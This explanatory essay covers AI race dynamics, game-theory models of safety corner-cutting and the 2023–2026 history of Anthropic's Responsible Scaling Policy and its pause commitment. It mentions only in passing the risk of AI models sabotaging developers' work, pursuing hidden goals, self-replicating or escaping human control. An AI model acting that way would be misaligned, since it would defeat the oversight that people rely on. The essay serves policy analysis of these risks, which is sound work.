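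The institute that scores the companies has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share those concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes. When the index came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company that disagrees with the institute about the danger is therefore at a slight disadvantage.

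Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their weights and leave customers to add the safety controls they need. It also argued that open models let independent people scrutinise the technology. Leaving some safeguards to customers is reasonable, but that does not explain why Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, lacks a full framework of its own. Customers with bad intentions are also unlikely to add any controls.

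Each company's grade is an average from seven reviewers, who chose their own weights. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or split between B and D. Small differences in the average can also change the letter. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in this edition with an average of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. It would probably have kept its C+ if one reviewer had marked it a third of a grade higher throughout. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the same letter although their averages differed by 0.27.

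These weaknesses matter less for the highest and lowest scores, since one reviewer changing their grades could not plausibly put Mistral level with Anthropic. The two studies also broadly agree on the four companies they both cover. Wang and colleagues placed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta, and the institute's panel did the same eighteen months later with different methods. But a low grade gives a company's engineers much less to work with than the *Gender Shades* test did, because facial recognition companies could rerun that test to see whether they had improved, and no company can rerun a panel's judgement.

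The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all retreated from their pledges to pause. Anyone can check this by comparing the old policies with the new ones, without relying on the grades or trusting the institute. The reviewers said the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

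## The race model: why a careful company may cut corners

Four leading developers have retreated from their pledges to pause, and game theory offers an explanation that holds even if all four were sincere. A company that slows down to be careful may lose to a rival that does not, so managers who want safe AI may take more risk than they would if nobody were close behind them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents this idea in a model simple enough to work through by hand, and many later studies of AI races cite it.

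### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

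Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). The trailing team can win only if its safety level is more than Δ below the leader's level, s. It would then succeed safely with a probability just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The trailing team therefore does better by undercutting the leader when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can be as safe as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, but it loses the race if it is any safer than that.

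With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts that chance to 20 per cent. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.2, the leader takes full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. The three leaders behave differently, though they dislike disaster equally, because of how close the rival is and how much both teams mind losing.

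### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also let capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu). A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster, in per cent, for three example races.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
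| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and a team that knows only that it is weak takes risks to make up for it. More teams usually mean more danger, because the top two are more likely to be close together. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

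The result on information, which seems to favor secrecy, depends on the teams choosing their precautions only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, pause and resume at any time, and finds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The longer a firm can conceal its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. A team in any race can use information to see how little safety it can get away with, but in a long race it can also use it to notice that a rival has broken a truce. AI companies release one model after another, so the long race describes them better, and openness about the models they keep in-house probably does more good than harm.

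### What the model leaves out

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the first team to finish takes the whole prize. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then affiliated with OpenAI, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that being first is often worth less, because companies that enter later can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may even delay a release to benefit from their rivals' experiments, although a strong first-mover advantage can still push them to deploy too early. An essay in Lawfare adds that knowledge leaks, so a leader that accelerates often helps its competitors catch up.

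Askell and colleagues suggest that the race could also be perpetual, with AI companies always competing to stay ahead. The companies would then have less reason to risk everything on one model, but moving fast would still help them when the race is close.

Precautions can improve a product as well as delay it, as happened when the facial recognition companies fixed the errors that *Gender Shades* had measured. But a company may also treat extra safety as a reason to go faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each use 5 per cent of their computing power for safety and 50 per cent for making their AI more capable. Requiring 25 per cent for safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent, but the companies also raise the share for capability to 75 per cent, which cancels part of the benefit. Gan took the starting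 risk of 75 per cent from an illustrative scenario, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the company that sells them. These pressures are weaker in AI, where customers see little of a developer's precautions and a catastrophe could cost more than the company can pay.

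### When companies can trust each other

Askell and colleagues describe a race to cut corners on safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each expects to gain by being careless. A company will cooperate only if it expects to do better by being careful than by being careless, given how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful too.

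In an invented example, two careful companies earn 10 each and two careless ones earn 4 each. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and its careless rival earns 12. Each company therefore earns more by being careless, whatever the other does. With a fine of 3 for carelessness, a company facing a careful rival earns more by being careful (10 rather than 9), but one facing a careless rival still earns more by being careless (1 rather than 0). A company will then be careful only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. So a moderate penalty can make trust enough to keep both companies careful, which it would not be without the penalty.

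Companies can build trust more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly, because each can punish the other later. Outside enforcement also helps. Askell and colleagues compare two industry schemes, Responsible Care in the American chemicals industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful sanctions. None of the voluntary AI commitments of 2023 and 2024 came with such a regulator.

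Penalties do not help in every race, according to Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*. In their model, a team that skips precautions works faster, say 1.5 times as fast, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. When the prize is near, the results depend on the size of that risk:

- Below about 33 per cent, the teams do better on average if they all skip precautions, since the faster progress outweighs the setbacks. Regulation only delays the benefits.
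- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would all do better by being careful, but a careless team can take the whole prize from a careful one, so carelessness spreads. Regulation helps here.
- Above 78 per cent, the danger is enough to keep teams careful, and regulation changes nothing.

When the prize is far off, teams care more about what they earn along the way, and careful teams tend to do well without regulation. Han and colleagues even find conditions in which society should encourage teams to take more risk.

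The model measures welfare as the average payoff of the teams in the race. That is a serious limitation for AI policy, because a regulator who also counted harm to bystanders would want to intervene well below a 33 per cent risk of disaster. Still, the lower threshold is a useful warning that a rule can do more harm than good when the danger is small.

### Is it futile to hold back alone?

Companies often argue that if a careful company slows down, a less careful one will press ahead, so the public will be no safer and the careful company will have lost its influence. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it gave up its pause commitment in February 2026.

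In the two-team race, the argument holds only sometimes. The leader in the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, can win only with a safety level of 0.4 or lower. If it chooses 0.6 instead, the trailing team wins with a safety level just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster is still about 60 per cent. But if the leader commits in advance to full safety, the trailing team can win at just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20 per cent. The leader loses the race, but its expected payoff is still about 0.4 because it places some value on a rival's safe success. Armstrong and colleagues do not work through this case, since teams in their model cannot make such commitments.

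A third team can reverse the result. If it is only 0.05 behind the second, the two race each other once the leader steps back. The winner's safety falls to 0.1, so the leader's restraint raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 90 per cent. This is the strongest argument for a careful company staying in front, and it depends on several close rivals taking only as much care as competition dictates.

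Recent models also reach mixed conclusions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The researchers explain in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that if one company can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. They also find that once there are enough competitors, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. That would help explain why some executives warn the public about AI while investing billions in it.

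Gan is less hopeful about a company acting alone. In Gan's model, a common rule lengthens the most dangerous period of development from 18 to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost. Rivals may even speed up in response to a small act of restraint if the prize for winning is modest compared with what each company keeps anyway. Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at an assumed speed, so the large gap between racing and the common rule partly results from that assumption.

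Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger is high enough, even firms that care only about their own profits may slow down together without government intervention. When the danger is low they race, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. But companies would have to agree on how large the danger is, and a company that thinks disaster is unlikely will see no reason to pause.

A company that holds back on its own can therefore do some good, especially if it has few close rivals and they believe its promise. But this is a poor substitute for a rule that binds everyone, so several proposals in 2026 called for developers to slow down together. A company that sincerely believes it is futile to hold back alone has a strong reason to support such a rule.

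### How people behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on people. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and could then end at any time.

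The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people who disliked risk would be more careful. The data supported neither prediction. In a further analysis of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the statistical evidence for this was much weaker, despite the paper's title. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions failed, so both still need to be confirmed in another experiment.

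Unlike a player in this game, who risked only their own winnings, an AI company also endangers other people and makes such decisions through boards and committees. Even so, copying an opponent's last move is close to what a competitor clause lets a company do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested leading language models on the same game and found that they followed more extreme policies than people, so the models would be a poor substitute for human players in studies of how managers behave.

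### Talking a race into being

A company's behaviour depends on the race it believes it is in. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, therefore consider the risks of race talk separately from those of an actual race, and suggest describing AI development in ways that encourage cooperation. Talk of a contest that one side must win whatever the consequences raises enmity in the sense used in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and the effect could be large. With a lead of 0.2, increasing enmity from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 per cent, even though no team's technology has changed.

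Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents that American companies have often invoked competition with China when they wanted something from the government. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded it was a sales pitch.

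Transformer argues that the Chinese government is less interested in AGI than Washington assumes. China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading useful applications through the economy. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money to do so than their American rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who says the real race is "between predominantly US-headquartered companies".

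Talk of a race with China could still cause one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold, even if it is not racing now. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it harder to argue for safeguards in China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a cycle in which competitive rhetoric justifies the behaviour that makes each side insecure, and says companies amplify those fears to avoid regulation. The companies may have that motive, but their argument could still be correct. American companies are also competing with one another, regardless of what China does.

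### Telling pressure from an excuse

If competition really forces a company to cut corners, we would expect it to test for longer and add safeguards when it has a comfortable lead, and to cut back when a rival closes in. A company that uses competition as an excuse will cut back in both situations. The difference should be clearest when the pressure eases, for instance because a law binds all the company's rivals. We would then expect a company that had dropped a safeguard reluctantly to bring it back.

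*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines structural biologists, who compete to be the first to publish the shapes of molecules. A public database includes an objective measure of each result's quality. The most promising projects attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster, but the quality of their work was lower. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to publish first, which is good evidence that competition caused the rushing. Improving the poor results would cost an estimated $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

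Nobody has a comparable database for AI companies, which rarely disclose how long they tested a model or what they left out. But researchers could compare products within one company. If the company rushes its reviews of chatbots, where rivals are close, but takes its time with products that have no serious competitor, the pressure is probably real. Internal messages can also provide evidence. The Microsoft executive who told the ethics and society team about the hurry to get OpenAI's models to customers was describing the pressure to colleagues, not trying to influence a regulator.

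Competition is a poor excuse for skipping a safeguard that would not delay a product, such as publishing the council's objections to OpenAI's adult mode or waiting for the Axon board's report on the Taser drone.

A company's lobbying is further evidence of whether a race is driving its behavior. As Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note, even a selfish company trapped in a race should want rules that also hold its competitors back. If a company blames its rivals for its own lack of caution but opposes every rule that would bind them all, the race is more likely an excuse. Opposition to a single bill is much weaker evidence, since the bill may be badly written or fail to cover important foreign competitors. A company that objects on those grounds can show it is serious by naming a common rule it would accept.

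## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models, or to delay their release, if its safeguards fell behind. As far as outsiders know, the promise never forced the company to stop, but it led Anthropic to build stronger safeguards, and people outside the company relied on the promise. Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026, and competition was one of the main reasons it gave.

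### The policy of September 2023

The pause commitment was part of Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework in which "scaling" means making AI systems more capable. It covered only catastrophic risks, such as a model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, no company had published such a framework before, and eleven others had followed by early 2026.

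Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea it borrowed loosely from the American safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms:

- ASL-1 covered models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were not yet useful in practice. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level.
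- ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying themselves and surviving without human help.
- ASL-4 and above had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

Each level required two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have containment measures, mainly protection against theft, ready before it trained a model of that level, and deployment measures ready before anyone used the model. At ASL-3, security had to be good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights. The model also had to withstand attempts by world-class experts to get dangerous help from it, probably for many dozens of hours on each topic.

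A model can become dangerous partway through training, so Anthropic built a safety margin into its testing. It tested models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger a warning about a sixfold increase in effective compute before it became dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, it would trigger the warning at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger it, but Anthropic would test the model again at 396, well short of 600.

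When a model triggered a warning, Anthropic had to take these steps:

1. If the containment measures for the next level were ready, activate them and continue training.
2. If they were not ready, pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If it had, write a better test and revise the policy, with the board's approval, before resuming.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
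5. If the model had already passed the next level, lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, it called the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

### Revisions and the first real test

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 as version 2.0. The company had found some small lapses in the first year and listed them on its website. For example, one round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The new version allowed six months between tests instead of three, because the shorter interval had forced teams to rush. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold margin, which it could not measure with confidence. Instead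 of running fixed tests, staff now had to argue that a model was still well short of each of the "Capability Thresholds" in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024).

These changes dealt with problems such as fixed tests soon going out of date, but they also made the policy harder to check from outside. Anyone can see whether a model scored above 50 per cent, but judging whether a case is good enough requires access to the evidence. Early signs that a model could copy itself and act alone had previously required ASL-3 safeguards, but would now lead to more testing.

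Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it dropped its general promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. On 14 May, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that biological and chemical misuse was more likely to come from many users bypassing a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

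Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month. Its reasoning about insiders may have been correct, but it had lowered the security standard just before having to meet it.

Anthropic never established that its models had crossed the biological threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high (Anthropic, 2026). An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic therefore adopted the safeguards as a precaution, including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

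Anthropic says the policy led it to build these classifiers because staff knew that a launch depended on them. This is the best evidence that the pause commitment changed the company's conduct, but it comes from Anthropic itself, and some competitors have built similar classifiers.

The next threshold in the 2025 versions of the policy was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with a version that did not contain the threshold.

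### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Threshold | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends to every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
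| Help for people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help for expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with protection against theft by states |
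| AI with the access and skill to sabotage a developer's work | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that the AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| AI that dramatically speeds up research | Research better security, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish reports | Make a strong argument covering hostile states, malicious employees and the AI's own goals |

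Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row, but in the last it says that it alone cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Its unilateral promises are therefore firmest where it already has safeguards and weakest for the most powerful models. Williams and Freund emphasise that Anthropic lowered only its commitments to stronger future safeguards, not any safeguard already in place.

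Anthropic added two forms of public reporting to make up for this. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates. These are not "hard commitments", but the company promises to grade itself on them. One goal was to build a system that finds ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and achieved the goal on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

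The second is a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers every publicly available model and any unreleased model that poses significantly greater risks, and it must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than sixty pages to the danger that the company's models might pursue harmful goals in high-stakes settings. Those pages include a section on limitations, such as the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes.

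Anthropic must have outside experts review a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, one past the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and publish their comments, but they cannot block a model. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, if they rely largely on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already impose.

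### What rivals have to do with it

The original policy made only a narrow exception for competitors' actions. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that another company's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous, because that reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom". Anthropic widened the exception in each of the policy's two major rewrites.

| Version | How rivals could affect Anthropic's safeguards |
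|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Anthropic could loosen them in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, after consulting governments |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Anthropic could lower them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so that Anthropic added little risk |
| 3.0 onwards (2026) | Anthropic must delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety case only if it has a clear lead or all its relevant competitors can make such a case |

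Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and must strengthen them if its rivals are careful or far behind. Previously, it started with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless.

Neither condition for a delay is likely to hold often. Anthropic needs evidence about models that its competitors keep secret to know that it has a clear lead. The other condition requires strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model is careful, so one careless company would release Anthropic from the duty. Anthropic has no duty to delay if it is level with a careless rival, which is when a race is most dangerous. It has promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at similar or lower cost, but it has not promised to delay a model while it does so.

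Google DeepMind's clause is simpler and lets the company take rivals' publicly available models into account. Meta's 2025 framework, since replaced, had a similar effect. It reserved the strictest response for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model could fall outside that category if a rival had an equally capable one. OpenAI also has a competitor clause. Google's and Meta's clauses can only reduce what a company has to do, whereas Anthropic's can also require it to wait.

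### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said it had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together. But it was often unsure whether a model had reached one, which weakened its case to others. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. RAND, an American research institute, calls its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and expects companies to need help from the national security agencies.

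Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Ambiguous thresholds are a poor reason to give up a pause commitment. Under the original policy, Anthropic would have paused first and resolved its doubts afterwards. When it was unsure about the biology threshold, it adopted the safeguards anyway. The uncertainty made it harder to convince other companies, but did not prevent Anthropic from acting alone.

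The argument about impossible safeguards is much stronger. If a company promises to pause until it can keep out the world's best-equipped spies, it may be promising to pause indefinitely. Anthropic could have kept the commitment in name by setting easier standards for the higher levels, and it deserves some credit for not doing so.

The argument about pace depends on how many rivals there are. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that steps back can make disaster more likely if two close rivals then race each other, but less likely if there is only one rival. Anthropic had several close rivals in 2026, so its fear was reasonable. The argument would be more convincing if Anthropic had also pressed hard for a rule that applied to all of them. Williams and Freund thought in March 2026 that it was doing less than its own reasoning implied it should, though they recognised the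 difficult political climate. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, feared that "overreaching" could do harm when there was no strong political will to slow AI down.

Another problem with the old policy, according to Williams and Freund, was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. They thought the company had three options: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for careless rivals, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last as the most honest, although their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative and they still think it makes the release of a dangerously risky model more likely.

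Anthropic could also have kept the promise until the situation it feared arose, which would have kept pressure on its staff to finish safeguards on time. But it might then have had to abandon the promise with a finished model waiting for release, which would have looked far worse. Even after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic could have made firmer promises that did not depend on its rivals. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals, or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain level of ability.

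They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments and cite Anthropic's example, without publishing anything like its Risk Reports. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges, but that does not show that those companies were following Anthropic.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke its promise to pause. He thanks the company for announcing the change before needing to use it, and agrees that nobody should pause just because an outdated document requires it. But he thinks people relied on the promise, and that breaking it has made future agreements between companies and governments harder. He now regards everything in the policy as a statement of intent.

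His best evidence is what Anthropic's staff told people. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic obviously had not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew bind him. In 2026 a member of Anthropic's board used the same image to explain why the company wanted more flexibility than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", Semafor reported.

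Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Hubinger said he had only claimed that the policy stated clearly where the limits were, not that they would never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks version 3.0 is an improvement, but wrote that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement".

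Thomas's account fits the documents best. Anthropic did not violate the policy by changing it, because the policy always allowed for revision and Anthropic followed the policy's procedure. But in 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected most changes to be incremental, and it mentioned a "substantial loosening" only as a response to an extreme emergency. In February 2026 it loosened the policy substantially without claiming such an emergency. Williams and Freund are less troubled, because the exception for careless rivals made the promise conditional and they never thought a pause likely. They still agree that Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the promise was binding.

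Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute jokingly summarized the change as Anthropic saying "You can trust that we'll keep all our safety promises" in 2024 and "Nvm" (never mind) in 2026. His summary omits the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic promised in 2023, built and has kept. Anthropic could maintain those safeguards while continuing to develop models, but it withdrew the commitment that might have required it to stop.

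### Moving the research threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, which made the company's reporting somewhat more independent. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, narrowed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December.

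The threshold for automated research, which now decides when the strictest duties apply, changed twice. Under the February version, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the overall rate of progress, rather than researchers' productivity. The difference is large because gains in AI multiply. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, two years' progress in one year brings an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

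Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the overall rate of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration is likely. The second condition does not apply if AI tools are speeding up research dramatically but overall progress stays constant because other sources of progress have slowed. Anthropic argues that this trend might continue, whereas the threshold should detect the start of a runaway acceleration.

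The definition is coherent, but it lets Anthropic rely on AI for much of its research before the strictest duties apply. It also leaves in place the incentive that Williams and Freund described, because Anthropic still decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, faces costs if it has, and can redefine the threshold as models approach it.

Anthropic may have declared by November 2026 that it had crossed the threshold, despite those drawbacks. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, relays a *Financial Times* report that the company activated part of the policy just before its stock market debut. It also cites a claim that Anthropic changed its filing from saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold to saying that it "has met" it. If this second-hand account is right, Anthropic will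 need an outside review of its next Risk Report should the public version leave out too much. The company would also have to delay its most capable models if it had a clear lead.

Since April the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This only restates a freedom that every company has.

### "Not a safe AI company"

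On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, announced a public statement against the company in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

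More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of accelerating AI. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face. Such a mixed group probably agrees on little beyond the text. Some signatories run AI companies and may object more to Anthropic's influence over regulation than to the risks it takes.

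Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. It did weaken its pledges, as the statement charges, but "quietly" is unfair to version 3.0, which the company announced with a long explanation and a record of past changes. The word better fits the exclusion of insiders in May 2025, which Anthropic made by amending a footnote. The charge about lobbying is in some tension with Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic had pushed too little for regulation, although a company can do too little and still favour rules that suit it.

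Critics mainly accuse Anthropic of racing to build the technology it warns about. Anthropic's defence, as in February, is that others would build it less carefully if it stopped. Tegmark, who signed the statement, is not persuaded. According to Techkoll, he says that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI is the company's competitive advantage. If he is right, the company presented the race to investors as an opportunity rather than as a danger it had reluctantly accepted.

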